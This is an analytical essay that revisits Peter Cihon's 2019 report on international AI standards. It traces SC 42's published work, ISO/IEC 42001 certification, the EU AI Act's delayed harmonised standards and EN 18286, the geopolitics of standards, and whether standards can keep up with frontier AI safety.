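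Cihon also wanted a plan for spreading each standard, covering who might adopt it first, which policies would help and what researchers could do. He thought researchers should concentrate on areas that companies would otherwise neglect. Driverless cars needed less of the researchers' attention, in his view, because no company or government wants standards that endanger its own customers or citizens.

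Others have since done some of this research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Center for a New American Security held workshops in autumn 2022 on how standards had developed in other industries. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed insiders, which helped fill the gap Cihon had found in research on company influence. They had to rely on interviews because there is little public information on who proposes and drafts standards, and no public dataset showing who adopts them.

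According to Fort, NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards treated incident response plans and shared methods for testing models as urgent and ready for standardisation. Under the plan, techniques for interpreting and explaining AI systems needed more basic science first. A committee could therefore have started on parts of Cihon's safety standard by then. However, the nearest equivalent to his risk levels came from AI companies' own safety frameworks.

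### Making caution a habit

The last recommendation was to use standards to change the culture of AI development. Cihon thought that a lab adopting an international standard accepts that outsiders have a stake in how the lab works. Product teams that already knew about standards could pass careful habits on to research teams. Campaigners could give responsible labs better publicity, which would help those labs recruit.

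He also proposed building standards into the tools that researchers use. Training software could require researchers to describe a model's safety risks, and how they would reduce those risks, before training began. Popular software, such as the libraries Cihon cited, TensorFlow and PyTorch, already shapes how people work without any committee's approval. Microsoft had adopted a related practice called Datasheets for Datasets, in which teams document the characteristics and possible biases of their data.

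A built-in checklist would reach many more people than a document they have to buy from ISO. But it would be easy to bypass, because anyone can remove the questions from open-source software, and a researcher in a hurry can type a few words and carry on. Some companies adopted ISO 14001 largely for show, even though it involved outside audits, and a checklist would be easier to adopt for show if nobody read the answers. The checklist would probably help most in labs where a colleague reviews the answers before the training run can start.

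## Have international standards spread AI safety practices since 2019?

Standards bodies have written dozens of documents on AI since Cihon's report, and several leading developers are now certified for how they manage AI risks. Certification requires a company to have a process for dealing with risks, but the company still decides most of what counts as safe enough. The EU has given one AI standard legal force, though European bodies wrote it themselves instead of adopting an international one.

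### What SC 42 has produced

In December 2020, ISO counted six published SC 42 standards and another 22 in development. By June 2026, it listed 43 published documents and 49 in development. Some of the 43 are only technical reports, and several deal with big data. Others cover data quality, bias, explainability and the controllability of automated systems.

In 2019, Cihon found a gap in standards for precautions during fundamental research, and none of the 92 titles refers to such precautions. A more general standard, such as the one on AI system life cycles, could still apply to some of a lab's work. The standards projects closest to Cihon's concerns had reached very different stages.

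| Project | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logging by AI systems | Final draft |
| Human oversight of AI systems | Final draft |
| Describing AI systems' methods and capabilities | Enquiry draft |
| Risks of generative AI | Committee draft |
| Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave | Preparatory stage |
| Data for reporting AI incidents | Preparatory stage |

The capabilities project could contribute to the common measure Cihon wanted, but a framework for describing abilities is only a first step towards measuring them.

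SC 42 was also still amending its basic vocabulary to cover generative AI three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had published guidance on more efficient model training before guidance on red teaming. This order fits Cihon's prediction about which standards companies would favour, but two documents are weak evidence.

### A certificate for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation handles its AI. According to a 2026 article by Anda Bologa for the think tank CEPA, companies must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the standard with American and European approaches, adds that they must assess a system's impact if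 it could seriously affect people or society. They then repeat a cycle of planning, acting, checking the results and making corrections. ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 have the same structure, so many companies already know the format.

Private auditors issue the certificates, which typically last three years, and return each year for a shorter audit. ISO published a separate standard for these auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). Official approval of auditors is also recent. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reported that Canada's standards council had accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 by September 2025. The British accreditation service approved its first in January 2026.

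*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a certificate does not show that any particular AI system is safe, lawful or fair. Under the standard, what counts as an unacceptable risk also depends on the organisation's circumstances, its contracts and the law. Suppose two labs find that their models give some help to people trying to make a biological weapon. One lab delays its release and the other decides the risk is tolerable. If both followed a documented process and no law or contract required otherwise, both could keep their certificates.

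There is no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) gives an industry estimate of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026, but NovelVista sells training courses on the standard and does not explain how the figure was calculated. By comparison, ISO (2025) counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 in its 2024 survey. Even if the true number for ISO/IEC 42001 were ten times the estimate, it would be less than 4% of that total. However, ISO/IEC 42001 is much newer and may need more time.

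The few certificate holders include some of the most important AI developers. CEPA names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM. OpenAI has therefore adopted a standard that it barely helped develop. Bologa says the certificate is valuable because nervous corporate customers want evidence of an outside audit.

But Bologa says that Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft certified only parts of their AI operations. Customers may learn little from a cloud business's certificate about the research that produced its models. It is also unclear how much the certified companies changed to qualify, because a large company may already have had most of the procedures. Without a public register of certificate holders, researchers would struggle to compare certified and uncertified companies in the way Potoski and Prakash did for ISO 14001.

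Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception to the generally low adoption of international AI standards. They said a certificate for a particular language model would be harder to offer, because developers change their models so often that the certificate might lose its value soon after an auditor issued it. A certificate for the organisation lasts longer because it is less specific to any one model.

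### What happened in European law

The EU's AI Act is the best test so far of Cihon's argument that governments can give voluntary standards legal force. The Act sets broad requirements for AI in high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and the European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. Once the Commission cites the resulting harmonised standards in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover.

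The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers updated in October 2026, says the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In May 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because of these delays. The rules for listed high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI inside products that the EU already regulates will apply from 2 August 2028.

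Cihon saw standards as a fairly quick way to make international rules, but in Europe the wait for standards helped delay rules that legislators had already passed.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, records that the standard gained its legal effect on 14 October 2026. The other standards the Commission requested were still in development that month.

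ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management, but it did not match the law closely enough. BSI (2026), the British standards body, explains in its slides that Article 17 of the Act requires a strategy for complying with the law, including how the company will have its systems assessed. Neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides one. The European committee therefore wrote its own standard, which Adam Leon Smith calls "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Europe will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly, but Roberts and Ziosi expect European and international standards to diverge in other areas.

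Cihon was right that a government could make an AI standard matter, but wrong to expect that this would necessarily spread an international one. According to CEPA's article, companies will probably adopt both standards: ISO/IEC 42001 for customers worldwide and EN 18286 to comply with European law. Large companies can afford two sets of consultants and auditors, but small ones may struggle to pay for this duplication, which common standards were supposed to prevent.

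Who writes standards also matters more when they have legal force. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wanted the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open.

For general-purpose models, including large language models, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards by October 2026. It directs developers to a Code of Practice instead. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but following it does not bring the same presumption of compliance.

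### Trade rules and customers

The TBT Agreement gives governments broad room to depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Roberts and Ziosi say this leads to different standards in practice. If another country complained that EN 18286 departs from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU could answer that the international standard omits some of what Article 17 of the AI Act requires. It could also say that EN 18286 is voluntary, because the Act lets companies show compliance in other ways.

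Pressure from customers seems to have done more, though it also has limits. Each customer for general-purpose AI has less influence than the car companies that made their suppliers adopt ISO 14001, because AI customers are spread across the economy and only a few companies sell the best models. Customers have evidently made developers want a certificate that lets them set their own limits on risk. It would be harder to make developers accept one that could force them to withhold a profitable model.

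The certificate may also help a company in court. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a certified management system as evidence of due care in a negligence claim, similar to the protection from lawsuits that Cihon suggested. This gives companies a reason to get certified, but it could also reward them more for good paperwork than for safe systems.

### Did AI standards become political?

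Cihon forecast that AI standards would become more political and used 5G, the latest generation of mobile networks, as his example. Europe and the United States had used incompatible 3G systems, and a single standard came to dominate only with 4G. For 5G, companies and governments expected one world standard from the start. Anyone who owned patents on the technology in that standard could collect royalties from everyone who used it. Cihon cites an estimate that the American company Qualcomm held about 15% of 5G patents and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, about 10%.

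Huawei got its preferred coding method for control signals between phones and networks adopted into the 5G standard. The US government blocked a foreign takeover of Qualcomm, partly because it worried the deal might help China gain influence over the standard. Cihon thought that once one country tried to shape AI standards, others would have to join in or risk putting their companies at a disadvantage. As a warning, he pointed to American machine tool makers, which did not try to influence global standards and declined sharply, while the German and Italian industries took part and stayed strong.

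More countries have joined SC 42, as Cihon expected. It had 31 participating members in December 2020 and 45 by 2025. This could reflect national rivalry, but governments had many other reasons to become interested in AI during those years.

The clearest political division in AI standards is over how much to regulate AI, whereas the contest over 5G was about whose technology everyone would pay for. According to CEPA, the United States promotes a voluntary risk framework from NIST, which has no official certificate, and otherwise relies on existing laws and state rules. The EU has binding rules and is writing standards to fit them. Britain relies on its existing regulators, Japan has passed a law to promote AI, and Singapore prefers voluntary testing.

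The financial stakes have also been smaller so far. A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 describes procedures, so it creates far fewer opportunities for patent royalties than a radio standard does. Cihon noted that the incentives in 5G might be larger than those in AI. An AI standard that favoured one developer's technology or tests could provoke a fight more like the one over 5G.

### Can standards keep up with frontier AI?

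Roberts and Ziosi studied whether standards could make large language models fairer, and used this case to think more broadly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Their interviewees thought standards could help but described four obstacles: unequal participation, slow procedures, weak reasons for adopting standards, and disagreements about values.

Adoption is limited partly because formal standards overlap with guidance from industry groups and governments, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. A company can also pick whichever set of rules suits it best.

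Standards committees struggle with questions of value because they settle disputes on technical grounds, while people and legal systems disagree about what is fair. Under the four-fifths rule in the United States, for example, an employer that hires 50% of male applicants may be suspected of discrimination if it hires fewer than 40% of female applicants. One interviewee said that applying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. An ISO/IEC report on bias mostly avoids the problem by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy.

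Language models make even the technical part harder. Researchers have well-tested ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts job applicants into two groups, because they can compare its decisions with an expected result. A language model writes text for many purposes, so there is no single set of decisions to check. SC 42's 2024 standard on treating bias covers classification (assigning categories) and regression (predicting numbers), and does not focus on language models.

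Roberts and Ziosi would leave established, "trailing-edge" issues to standards bodies, but say that fast-changing, "leading-edge" issues need other organisations. A shipping container needs no further rules once a standard sets its dimensions and required performance, but tests for AI models have to change as the models improve.

They also considered whether newer organisations should replace ISO, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet standards. They rejected the idea because companies have weaker reasons to agree on strict safety rules than on internet protocols, and ISO and IEC already work with regulators and auditors who can provide some of the incentive that companies lack.

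This evidence comes from a single case, which Roberts and Ziosi do not present as representative of AI governance as a whole. Fairness may be unusually hard to standardise because people want different outcomes. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI system should not help terrorists or escape human control, so disagreement about values might be less of an obstacle to safety standards, though people would still disagree about how much risk to accept. But fairness is a relatively mature field, and if standards bodies struggle to keep up with research on bias, they will probably find it harder to keep up with newer research on dangerous capabilities. The interviewees were also experts on standards, and some had an interest in their own organisation's work.

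Government AI safety institutes could supply some of the leading-edge tests, as Fort's proposal implies, but they would need closer links with the standards bodies.

For now, the most detailed rules for frontier AI are mostly in companies' own safety frameworks, where a developer explains which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. A company can update its framework as soon as it learns something new, while changing an ISO standard takes several rounds of comments and votes. But a company can weaken its framework just as quickly if a competitor gets ahead, and Cihon wanted enforced standards to remove that temptation.

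The EU's Code of Practice limits this freedom somewhat by specifying what the frameworks developers write must contain. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a framework must describe who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. Developers must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. This is close to the culture of caution that Cihon hoped standards would create, but it comes from a European code instead of an international standard.

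### What Cihon thinks now

A few years after the report, Cihon commented on a new proposal for AI safety standards. He still thought that standards could spread good practices and prepare the way for regulation, but he stressed that they can't easily influence a field's leading developers, who usually invent the best practices that standards then spread to everyone else. Standards therefore mostly raise the minimum level of safety. Using them to solve alignment would depart from how they normally work, though he did not think it was impossible.

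This role is more modest than the 2019 report suggested, and it fits the evidence better. If standards mainly help companies that are behind, success should be measured by whether ISO/IEC 42001 improves practices at thousands of ordinary developers rather than by which famous companies are certified. That improvement has hardly begun, with perhaps 350 certificates so far.

Cihon suggested that people concerned about alignment might need their own standards body. He also wanted a regular survey of experts on which safety practices were ready to standardise. This could keep a committee from standardising a practice too early, although experts might agree only on fairly basic measures. He also favoured making standards freely available. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006 alone, which OpenAI can afford far more easily than a student or a small charity that wants to check an auditor's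 work.

His other priority was European standards, because the AI Act would rely on them and companies might use them outside Europe. The first reason has held up well, since EN 18286 has a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. Whether companies will follow European standards outside Europe is still uncertain, especially as most of them do not exist yet.

### If alignment allows only one attempt

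Shah had doubted that standards could help much with alignment if developers get only one attempt at it. A reader of his newsletter replied that regulation could still help by reducing races to the bottom. Shah agreed, and explained that his doubt was about rules that try to solve the technical problem directly. Rules that reduce competitive pressure do not require knowing the technical solution.

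This distinction helps Cihon's case, because a standard could slow a race without specifying how to align an AI system. For example, rival labs could agree to pause training when a model reaches a certain level of ability, if they had a common way to measure that level and an outsider to check it. ISO/IEC 42001 helps little with this, since it lets each organisation decide which risks to accept. SC 42's project on describing capabilities may be more useful, but labs or governments would still have to agree on the limit and enforce it.
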